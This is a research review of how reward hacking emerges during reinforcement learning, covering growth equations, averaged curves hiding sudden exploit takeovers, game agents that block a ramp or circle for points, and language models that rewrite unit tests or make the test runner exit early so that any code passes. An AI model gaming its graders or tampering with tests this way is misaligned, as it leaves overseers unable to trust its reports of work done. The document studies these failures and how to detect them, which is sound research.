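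Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty in 12 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair had the same judge and seed, but one used easy problems and the other hard ones. An exploit took hold only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and on neither set in the other five. Some exploits on easy problems did not spread even though they could have been expected to earn more than nine rewards per step at the start, while on hard problems about two per step was sometimes enough. An exploit that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The experiment shows that difficulty matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of GRPO's scaling from that of weaker competition from honest answers.

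Prompts that the policy solves about half the time have more influence on training overall than the hardest prompts. The positive advantages add up to 2.5 in a group with one success, compared with a maximum of 3.7 in a group with four. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) therefore favours training prompts with a high value of √(q(1 − q)), which peaks when the policy passes half the time. The selection criteria in several similar methods peak at the same pass rate. However, a single exploit may receive all the reinforcement on a hard prompt, whereas on a half-solved prompt four responses share it, and most of them are likely to be honest.

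Selecting prompts in this way could reduce the risk at the start of a run by avoiding problems that the policy almost never solves. But it could backfire later if an exploit raises the pass rate on an impossible problem from zero to a half, because the problem then becomes an ideal training prompt by this measure.

GRPO's scaling also changes the growth equation. If groups are very large and honest attempts always fail, p replaces q, and dividing by √(p(1 − p)) makes growth proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. The escape time then scales as 1/√p₀, between the two earlier results. But in groups of eight, a very rare exploit almost never appears twice in the same group, so dividing by the standard deviation just multiplies its advantage by a constant, about 2.8. This shortens the escape time, but it still scales as 1/p₀.

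### Accounting for traits that spread

The growth equations describe a single exploit with a known reward. Researchers have developed more general accounts of how any trait of a model's responses, such as length, flattery or use of an exploit, becomes more or less common during training.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start by giving each response a trait score s. For an exploit, s could be 1 if the response uses it and 0 if not. They then define ω as the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait level T is

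ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution by natural selection. The first term, *selection*, is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. It is positive if responses with the trait become more likely on average. The second term, *transmission*, covers changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for traits that researchers can identify from the text alone, such as whether a program stores answers, because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. It may not be zero for traits measured inside the network, because training can change how the model represents them.

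Suppose 2% of responses use an exploit and an update makes these responses 1.5 times as likely on average. The selection term is 0.02 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.01, so the share rises to 3%. If the update multiplies the exploit's probability p by 1 + Δ(1 − p), the selection term is Δp(1 − p), which gives the replicator equation again.

Selection can also spread traits that the reward ignores. If longer answers tend to be correct, training on correctness makes answers longer. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. They first demonstrated it in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses each. The trait had no effect on reward, but it became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. It could not spread if no response had it to begin with. The equation matched the simulated changes almost exactly.

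They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Over 100 updates, the sum of the estimated selection terms closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

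This confirms that a few sampled responses per question can account for how a common trait changes. The method can't forecast that change, because calculating ω requires the updated policy. It also misses a rare exploit if none of the sampled responses uses it, because the estimated selection term is then zero even if the exploit's probability has just doubled.

*Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD) has a more ambitious aim: to identify the training pressures that make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They verified it in experiments across different training pipelines and models.

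*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training tasks make a policy more likely to reason about what will earn reward. The model resembles the replicator equation, except that skills improve with practice and carry over between environments. A habit that helps in every environment gets more reinforcement than a skill specific to one task, which the other environments do little to support. In the simulations, adding environments allowed an initially rarer habit of reasoning about reward to win. The number of environments needed, plotted against the habit's starting probability on logarithmic scales, formed a roughly straight line.

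If the same reasoning applies to exploits, general ones should have an advantage in large and varied runs. A program that stores answers needs different answers for every problem, but a program that makes the test runner exit early could pass thousands of problems, and each success would make the model more likely to use it on the rest. The post does not test any of this on a language model, and it lists several unrealistic assumptions. For example, it assumes that every response falls into one of two classes, and that getting better at a task with one kind of reasoning does not help with the other kind.

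### Collapse without an exploit

The same feedback can concentrate a policy on one method even when the verifier is accurate. Suppose a policy can solve a problem by two correct methods, and both always earn full reward. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay constant because neither has an advantage. Under plain policy gradient, the more common method gets more reinforcement because the policy samples it more often. Geodesic proves that the more common method's lead then keeps growing as long as a worse option remains.

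Huang and colleagues argue that this kind of competition explains *strategy collapse*, their term for a sudden failure late in verifier-based training. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, as measured by the dot products K. In their experiments with two model families, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under GRPO, under two related algorithms, and under GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from the starting policy.

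Their explanation combines two theorems. In the first, these algorithms soon put nearly all the probability for a given prompt on one strategy, provided that the learning rate and response length meet certain conditions and the model keeps some accuracy. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies for any level of accuracy. Training keeps reducing the number of strategies until it falls below this minimum, and accuracy collapses. The first theorem holds only with high probability, so they expect an occasional run to avoid collapse.

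The step from concentration to failure is the least convincing part. A policy that kept one correct method for each problem would be highly concentrated and still accurate. Collapse seems more likely if the surviving strategy is the same across many problems and suits only some of them. Huang and colleagues do provide other evidence that the loss of strategies causes harm. They prompted the model with several solution methods for each question and added a term to stop any one method from outgrowing the others. Models trained this way remained stable where standard training methods collapsed. But the prompts could have helped for other reasons, such as showing the model useful methods it would rarely have tried.

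They also propose a warning signal based on how closely the responses in a group agree about the direction of the next update. For G responses with gradients vᵢ, taken with respect to the model's output logits, it is

‖Σvᵢ‖² / Σ‖vᵢ‖²

The value is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. They set an alarm threshold of 1.013 using models that had not yet gone through this training. In their GRPO example, the value crossed the threshold early and rose sharply shortly before accuracy fell. It should also rise when one exploit takes over, since nearly identical responses have nearly identical gradients, but they did not test it on exploits.

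A KL penalty slows concentration but does not necessarily prevent it. With two options and a penalty of strength β, the best policy's log-odds of choosing the higher-reward option equal the starting log-odds plus Δ/β, where Δ is the difference in reward. If an exploit starts at 1% of responses and gets 0.2 more reward than an honest attempt, a penalty of 0.1 holds it to about 7%. With a penalty of 0.01, the exploit ends up in virtually all responses. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of strategies, which is consistent with the collapses they saw despite penalties.

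A sudden drop in gold reward doesn't by itself show that the policy has found an exploit, because strategy collapse, in which the policy loses strategies it needs, can also cause one. The proxy reward helps to tell the two apart. The verifier accepts more responses as accuracy falls when an exploit takes over, whereas in strategy collapse an accurate verifier should accept fewer.

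## Why the same failure can look smooth or sudden

A smooth decline in gold reward does not rule out exploits, because most published curves average over many prompts, and often over several runs, and an average of sudden drops can be smooth. A curve's shape also depends on the horizontal axis and on how researchers score each response.

### Ten loopholes, one smooth average

Suppose a coding run draws its prompts equally from ten environments, each a family of tasks with its own verifier. Each verifier has one loophole that works only in that environment. The policy solves 60% of problems in each environment until an exploit takes over there, and then solves none. Measured from the start of the run, the time to each takeover is about 1.58 times the time to the previous one.

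| Takeover at step | Environments lost | Average gold reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 54% |
| 158 | 2 | 48% |
| 251 | 3 | 42% |
| 398 | 4 | 36% |
| 631 | 5 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 24% |
| 1,585 | 7 | 18% |
| 2,512 | 8 | 12% |
| 3,981 | 9 | 6% |
| 6,310 | 10 | 0% |

In each environment, gold reward is flat, drops from 60% to zero, and is flat again. Each drop lowers the average across environments by only 6 points. The drops are evenly spaced on a logarithmic step axis, so the average follows a nearly straight line that loses 30 points for every tenfold increase in steps. If each measurement uses 200 responses, its standard error is up to 3.5 points, which is enough to hide many of the 6-point drops.

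On a linear axis, the same average appears to fall quickly and then level off, because half of the loss comes in the first 631 steps. The shape depends mainly on how the onsets are spaced. Plain policy gradient would produce this spacing if each exploit were initially 1.58 times rarer than the one before. Under the replicator equation, the same starting rates would space the onsets evenly in training steps, so the average would fall in a straight line on a linear axis.

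*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents a similar effect when models attempt problems repeatedly. On any single problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When the success rate is averaged over problems, its negative logarithm falls much more slowly, as a power law. The power law comes from the many problems with very low success rates. One model did not have this pattern of success rates, and its results did not follow a power law.

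Separate drops are visible only if each finishes before the next begins. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses this condition to define stage-like learning in a simple model of how networks acquire skills. In the ten-loophole example, the smallest gap between takeovers is 58 steps. If each takeover lasted 44 steps, the drops would stay separate, but if each lasted 500, the first six would merge into one slope even without measurement noise.

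### Averaging over repeated runs

The table could also show the average of ten runs with different seeds, if each run had one loophole that worked on every prompt. No single run would look like that average. Just after step 1,000, for example, the average is 24% because six runs score zero and four still score 60%.

*Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces warnings about this problem with group averages back to the 1930s. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy. The jumps came at different times, so average accuracy rose gradually. When they lined up the learners by the moment of the jump, the average showed a clear step. When they did the same with data from people learning a rule for sorting images, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials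 to the next.

Neural networks can behave similarly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many network sizes, the runs split into successes and failures. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size could see either a smooth trend or a jump, depending on the seeds.

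Those experiments did not use reinforcement learning, but *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with loopholes. The step at which exploits reached half of all responses varied even between runs with the same settings.

### Smooth laws made of discrete steps

The smooth laws that relate a language model's error to its size and training may be averages of sudden changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, in order from most to least frequently useful. Suppose the kth piece helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(γ+1), for some positive constant γ. A network that has learned the first n pieces still makes avoidable errors on examples that need the rest. Adding up the shares for the unlearned pieces gives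 an excess error proportional to n^−γ, a smooth power law.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, but the average over subtasks declined smoothly. The results for real language models were less clear. Error in predicting some words fell at one model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. They acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might explain this more simply, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run per size.

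Exploits can also produce a smooth decline if they cause many small drops at different times. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) notes that the number of tasks must be large for such drops to add up to a smooth power law. The rest of the comparison is only an analogy, because Michaud and colleagues treat the pieces of knowledge as independent, whereas exploits compete for the same responses. A general exploit, such as making the test runner exit early, could also take over all ten environments at once. This work also gives no evidence that the frequencies of exploits follow a power law.

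With enough loopholes, the gradual and sudden accounts of reward hacking become hard to tell apart. A thousand loopholes, each affecting 0.1% of prompts, would look like gradual drift in any practical evaluation. The "many small errors" of the gradual account could be sudden changes on individual prompts.

### The KL cost of a takeover

A takeover can also look gradual because of the horizontal axis. Suppose an exploit's share of responses rises from p₀ to p while all other responses keep their relative proportions. Exploit responses are then p/p₀ times as likely as at the start, and other responses are (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) times as likely. Averaging the logarithms over the trained policy's responses gives

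KL = p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

If the exploit starts at one in a million responses and grows to half of them, the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at least 0.5 × log(500,000) + 0.5 × log(0.5), or about 6.2 nats.

Gao and colleagues confirmed their best-of-n formula up to about 10 nats, so the takeover falls within the range of their smooth curve. But best-of-n could not have revealed it, because even with 60,000 samples it would return a one-in-a-million exploit at most 6% of the time. A trained policy at the same distance of 10 nats could use the exploit in about three-quarters of its responses. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

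The next table follows this exploit as its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step and nothing else about the policy changes.

| Exploit share | Step | KL distance (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 92 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 116 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 138 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 160 | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 184 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The exploit's share rises suddenly when plotted against training steps, but in nearly a straight line when plotted against KL distance. This is because the policy hardly moves while the exploit is rare, so those steps add little KL distance. Gold reward would fall roughly as a parabola when plotted against d, the square root of KL distance, much like the decline in the best-of-n formula. A smooth curve against d is therefore weak evidence that a failure was gradual in training time.

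If the policy has already drifted, KL distance can even fall while an exploit takes over. Suppose the policy's ordinary responses have moved 49 nats from the initial policy, and the exploit then grows to half of all responses. The ordinary responses then contribute half of their 49 nats, so the total falls to about 31. On a plot against KL distance, measurements from this period would appear among those from earlier in the run and might be mistaken for noise.

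### Heavy-tailed errors

Heavy-tailed errors can do damage at even smaller KL distances. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, and their theorem applies when the starting policy's proxy reward has a finite average and a heavy tail, meaning that for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Under these conditions, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL distance arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably at such a small distance, so nearly all of the extra reward is error. This result does not require error and quality to be independent.

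For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is initially 1/x³, so one response in a billion has a reward above 1,000. Raising that share to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward and 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the share of responses with rewards above a million to one in a million adds just as much to the average reward but only 0.00003 nats to the KL divergence.

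With a pass-or-fail verifier, by contrast, an exploit must spread to many responses to raise the average reward much. If a pass earns 1, an exploit used in one response in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem also proves only that the bad policies exist, and training could rarely reinforce a response that the policy produces once in a billion attempts.

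Their search for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model overrates shows how much a response's starting probability matters. If 1% of responses were the highest-scoring text they found, the policy would be about 13 nats of KL divergence from where it started, and average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, an exploit that started out in one in a million responses could appear in more than 90% of them.

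Smooth declines do not require heavy tails, however. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models used by Gao and colleagues made errors that depended on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied such dependence. When quality and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected quality at a high proxy score m is approximately

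m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The analysis focuses on cases where quality varies more than error, in which expected quality always rises with proxy reward. But the formula also covers errors that vary more than quality and tend to favour bad responses. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, expected quality falls by 0.25 for every extra point of proxy reward. Optimizing the proxy then produces a steady decline in quality without any distinct exploit.

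### Scores that create a jump

All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability q, it gets all L tokens right with probability roughly q^L. As q rises from 0.8 to 0.98, accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from 11% to 82%.

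In arithmetic tests on models from the GPT-3 family, accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice answer.

The same thing can happen when a program must pass every hidden test to count as correct. Suppose there are 100 tests that fail independently. If the pass rate on individual tests slips from 99.9% to 99%, the share of fully correct programs falls from 90% to 37%. Real tests often fail together, which would weaken the effect. Reporting the share of tests passed alongside the share of fully correct programs would show whether the drop was an artefact of the scoring.

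Schaeffer and colleagues also found that small test sets made weak models appear to have no ability. Similarly, a sample of 200 responses has an 82% chance of missing an exploit that the policy uses 0.1% of the time. When researchers later detect the exploit, it may seem to have appeared suddenly.

But their argument does not show that a takeover is only an artifact of the metric. An exploit's share of responses is already a simple average, and converting it to log-odds doesn't change how many tasks the policy fails to do. The share also grows because each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, where no such feedback operates.

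Even for capabilities, continuous scores do not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve at the same tipping point whether it was measured by continuous scores or by accuracy. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

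### Measurements that tell the accounts apart

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any apparent jump by changing the metric, the data subset and the prompt, and by looking for an underlying mechanism. Four measurements are particularly useful for reward hacking.

| Measurement | Gradual decline | Exploit takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward in each environment | Many environments decline slowly together | Separate environments drop at different steps, or all drop at once |
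| Gold reward for each seed | Runs follow similar curves | Runs split into affected and unaffected groups |
| Log-odds of suspected exploits | No single behaviour accounts for the decline | One behaviour rises well before gold reward drops |
| Clusters of bad outputs | Many different faults | One or a few large clusters |

Environment curves can reveal large drops with few samples. With twenty responses per environment, the standard error is about 11 points, so a fall from 60% to zero is detectable but a drift of 5 points is not. Lining up the curves at onset makes a shared pattern easier to see, but it can exaggerate a step because every point before the threshold lies on one side of it by definition. Smith and Ell found in simulations that this barely affected jumps as large as those in their human data. It could matter more for small drops.

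Even within one environment, a smooth curve does not rule out an exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks six kinds of exploit separately. To allow for gradual growth, it estimates each exploit's onset with 12 pairs of thresholds and reports the range of estimates. A wide range suggests that the exploit spread slowly.

Seed curves need more runs than most projects can carry out. If an exploit takes over in half of all runs, there is a 25% chance that three runs all end the same way, which would hide the split. With ten runs, the chance is 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues used 80 seeds per setting in experiments with larger language models, enough to test statistically whether the results formed more than one group.

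Log-odds plots can reveal an exploit early, but when only 0.1% of responses use it, estimating the log-odds to within about 0.3 takes roughly 11,000 responses. Once researchers have an example of the exploit, they can instead calculate the probability that each saved checkpoint gives to that exact text. This takes much less compute but misses other versions of the exploit. Averaging over prompts can also make the plot curve even if it is straight for every individual prompt, because prompts where the exploit started out more common dominate the early average. Deng and colleagues' simulator keeps separate log-odds for each prompt.

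Clustering bad outputs can reveal an exploit nobody has thought to look for. Grouping them by text similarity will find near-identical programs but may miss a common trick written in different ways. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 word predictions by the similarity of their gradients, and many of the groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Researchers could try the same method on failed responses. A large cluster may reflect an exploit or just a harmless trait that happened to accompany high scores. Researchers can test this by removing the shared feature from a sample of responses and scoring them again. If the verifier still accepts them, the reward did not depend on that feature.

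## Sudden drops in games and control tasks

The claim that reward hacking can appear abruptly is based largely on experiments with games and simulated control tasks. An agent in these tasks takes hundreds or thousands of actions in a row, so one change of strategy, such as stopping a car at a junction, can alter everything that follows. The simulator can also calculate the intended objective directly, so the gold reward needn't come from a second model that may share the proxy's flaws.

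Pan and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind, using four environments. Depending on the environment, the policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers, sets lockdown rules during a simulated Covid-19 epidemic, doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane up a river.

They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these tasks. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, for example by penalizing lane changes too lightly. Others replaced a goal with a related quantity, such as using speed in place of travel time. One measured speed only near a junction. They then trained policies of different sizes on each proxy.

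| Environment | Proxy rewards | Gold reward fell as policies grew | Fall came with a sharp shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues call the sharp shifts *phase transitions*, a term for changes such as water freezing. Three of the four shifts come from traffic simulations, so they are not four independent confirmations.

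### The car that would not merge

The best-known case involves a highway with an on-ramp. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Small policies learn to merge their cars onto the highway, which slows the traffic there a little. Large policies stop their cars on the ramp and never merge, so the people stuck there don't arrive. Average speed goes up because the highway traffic keeps its speed and greatly outnumbers the cars on the ramp.

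Suppose 40 cars travel on the highway at 30 metres per second and four wait on the ramp. If the four merge and all the cars slow to 27, the average speed is 27. If the ramp stays blocked, 40 cars travel at 30 and four at zero, so the average is 27.3, about 1% higher. But if the policy could merge the cars more skilfully and slow traffic only to 28, merging would give the higher average. A small change in what the policy can do may therefore change which strategy earns the most proxy reward, and gold reward jumps at that point even though the best achievable proxy reward changes smoothly.

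*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the damage in the same environment. The gold reward was total commute time, counted as a negative number. A policy that imitated human drivers scored about −2,300, while policies trained on average speed had a median score of about −57,400. Speed is a reasonable proxy in ordinary driving because faster traffic means shorter journeys. The correlation breaks down when cars stop indefinitely on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. This resembles the extremal Goodhart effect that Gao and colleagues used to explain their smooth curves, except that here the policy reaches unfamiliar states by adopting a single strategy.

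Commute time is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the drop. But the size of the drop depends partly on how long the simulation runs, because a blocked car keeps adding to the total.

### Failures that look like competence, and a bug

In the epidemic simulator, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues found that a larger policy tightened restrictions earlier than a smaller one. It kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did better on the proxy's measures. But it also imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which the gold reward penalized as politically costly. An observer who didn't know about the missing cost might mistake this failure for good planning.

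In one Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the gold reward was the game score. Larger policies generally flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points, so proxy and gold reward rose together. But some policies exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. The trend across model sizes did not reveal this exploit, so checking whether gold reward falls with size is not enough to tell whether some runs find one.

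### Larger policies and longer training

Each point in the size comparisons is a separate policy at the end of its own training run, so the comparisons do not show how quickly any one policy changed. A large policy might have switched to blocking the ramp within a few updates, or it might have held its cars slightly longer after each update until they stopped moving completely.

In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training steps. Gold reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell, as the gradual account predicts. So the study most often cited for sudden failure contains a rise and fall over training time, and its phase transitions are across model size. Testing size alone would have missed the decline in Riverraid, since neither proxy there caused gold reward to fall as policies grew. Training time seems to have been a late addition to the study, because the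 abstract of an earlier workshop version lists model size, the resolution of the policy's actions and noise in its observations, but not training time.

The experiments on actions and observations also varied capability without varying training time. Finer control over actions lowered gold reward while proxy reward stayed similar. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy better information about infections, which also tended to lower gold reward. These results support the broader claim that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, but they provide little evidence about how quickly the failure happens.

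Even across model sizes, showing that a change is sharp takes many runs. If each network is four times as large as the last, a decline spread evenly between two sizes looks the same as an instant drop. Random differences between seeds can also create an apparent threshold. Suppose the probability that a run ends in an exploit rises evenly from 10% at the smallest of six sizes to 90% at the largest. With one run per size, there is a 44% chance of seeing a single clean switch, in which every policy below some size behaves well and every policy above it hacks. Five runs per size would usually reveal the gradual change, because at each of the two middle sizes there is only an 8% chance that all five runs end the same way. The traffic result is more convincing than a drop in score alone because the change in behaviour has a clear explanation, but that explanation doesn't establish how wide a range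 of sizes the transition covers.

Laidlaw and colleagues later trained five policies with different seeds on the faulty proxy in each environment. In traffic, the standard deviation of their gold reward was about 3,500. It would have been at least 22,000 if one of the five had behaved like the human-imitating policy, so all five runs evidently ended in reward hacking. Their final scores cannot show whether the hacking began at different times. The epidemic results were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 6.9 and a median of −29.6, compared with −12.3 for the imitation policy. One run avoiding reward hacking would produce about that spread, but other patterns would fit as well.

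Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran a rare test of training length in these environments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method compares episodes from a policy trained on the proxy with episodes from a reference policy, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for events the proxy overrates. They then trained policies on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic environments, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin environment. Pan and colleagues had seen gold reward fall without a sharp shift in the insulin environment too, which might mean that its reward fails in many small ways that are hard to correct. With only one such environment, the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

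Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that several rival methods became unstable as they collected more comparisons, because small changes in a reward function can greatly change how well the resulting policy performs. If control tasks are this sensitive in general, they may produce more abrupt failures than tasks in which a model writes a single answer.

### The boat race and the Atari agents

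The example of the boat that circled a lagoon for points predates all of this work. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game directly rewarded only hitting targets, not progress around the course, and the three targets in the lagoon reappeared by the time the boat circled back to them. The agent kept circling even though it caught fire and crashed into other boats.

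DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant to guide an agent towards the goal, and says that this one changed the best strategy from racing to circling. More training would therefore not have corrected the agent's behavior. A shaping reward that added reward when the boat got closer to the finish and subtracted the same amount when it moved away would have avoided the problem, because the gains and losses over a full circle would cancel out. OpenAI's account includes no learning curve.

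Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) do show a time course in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. A reward model learned what to reward from comparisons between pairs of clips, each under two seconds long. In most experiments, a program made these comparisons using the real score, which served as the gold reward. Normally the reward model kept learning from new clips as the agent improved. In a separate test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million actions.

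The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Training plots for these three games show the predicted reward rising while the real score falls sharply. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes in the learned rewards to timing. The learned rewards matched the score closely over stretches of 1,000 actions but less closely over stretches of 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong time.

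These curves are closer to the evidence required for the sudden account than anything in the comparisons of model size. But they show only one run per game, so we can't tell whether the fall would come at a similar point in repeated runs. The learning algorithm may also have made the change more abrupt. It estimates the value of each action and, after an initial period, picks the one with the highest estimate about 99% of the time. When a different action's estimate becomes the highest, even narrowly, the agent's behaviour in that situation switches almost completely. The policies in the earlier growth equations shift their probabilities gradually, as language models do under GRPO, so some of the abruptness might not carry over to them.

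When the reward model kept learning, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score while predicted reward rose, especially when some of the comparisons were wrong. Once an exploit was common enough to appear in the clips, new comparisons could lower its predicted reward. But people's comparisons created other loopholes. In Pong and Breakout, people preferred clips in which the agent hit the ball to clips in which it scored, so the agent could sometimes gain predicted reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

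### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Earlier scores might give no warning of a sharp transition, so Pan and colleagues proposed inspecting policies directly. A detector is given a trusted policy, whose behaviour people have judged acceptable, and must decide whether a second, unknown policy is hacking its reward. Their baseline detectors put both policies in the same situations, measured how much their action probabilities differed, and flagged the unknown policy if the difference was large.

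Given a randomly chosen hacking policy and a randomly chosen acceptable one, the baseline detectors ranked the hacking policy as more suspicious between about 45% and just under 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate depended on the task and on how the detector measured the difference, and no single measure was best throughout. A developer who did not already know the type of failure would have had little basis for choosing a measure.

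Laidlaw and colleagues identify a weakness in any comparison of action probabilities. In the insulin simulator, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than a safe one can look almost the same at each decision, yet leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Rare, irreversible actions cause a similar problem. If a safe policy has a 0.01% chance of making a disastrous choice at each decision and another policy has a 0.1% chance, the KL distance between them is only about 0.0014 nats per decision. Over the 5,760 decisions in an insulin episode, the chance of disaster is 44% for the first and 99.7% for the second.

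They proposed comparing how often each policy visits each situation, such as a given glucose level. They used this comparison as a penalty during training but did not test it as a detector. In the insulin environment, the imitation policy scored −72,600, and training on the proxy with no penalty scored −599,000. The best penalty on action probabilities prevented this collapse but did not improve on the imitation policy, scoring −73,400. The best penalty on situations visited scored −47,600.

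When a language model writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent under KL distance, because the situation at each step is just the text written so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. They can differ once a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the next situation then depends on how a program or a person responds.

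## Controlled runs against tests, judges and rubrics

Experiments with language models track proxy and gold reward throughout a single training run, which the comparisons of game-playing policies mostly don't do. Researchers train the policy against a grader with a known weakness and use a stricter grader to measure gold reward. Most of these experiments use GRPO to train open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

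### Tests that the policy can rewrite

The fastest takeover without any planted reward occurred in a coding experiment. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion), on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also replace the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested this.

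Training went through three phases. For about the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests still checked the answer and the policy's program got it wrong. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. It then went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. The pattern held across five seeds for both models.

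At step 20, a developer would have seen tampering decline and might have concluded that training was removing it. Wu and Tang suggest that the policy learned what a passing program looks like from trying to solve the problems. Alternatively, training may simply have amplified a few rewritten tests that happened to check nothing. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

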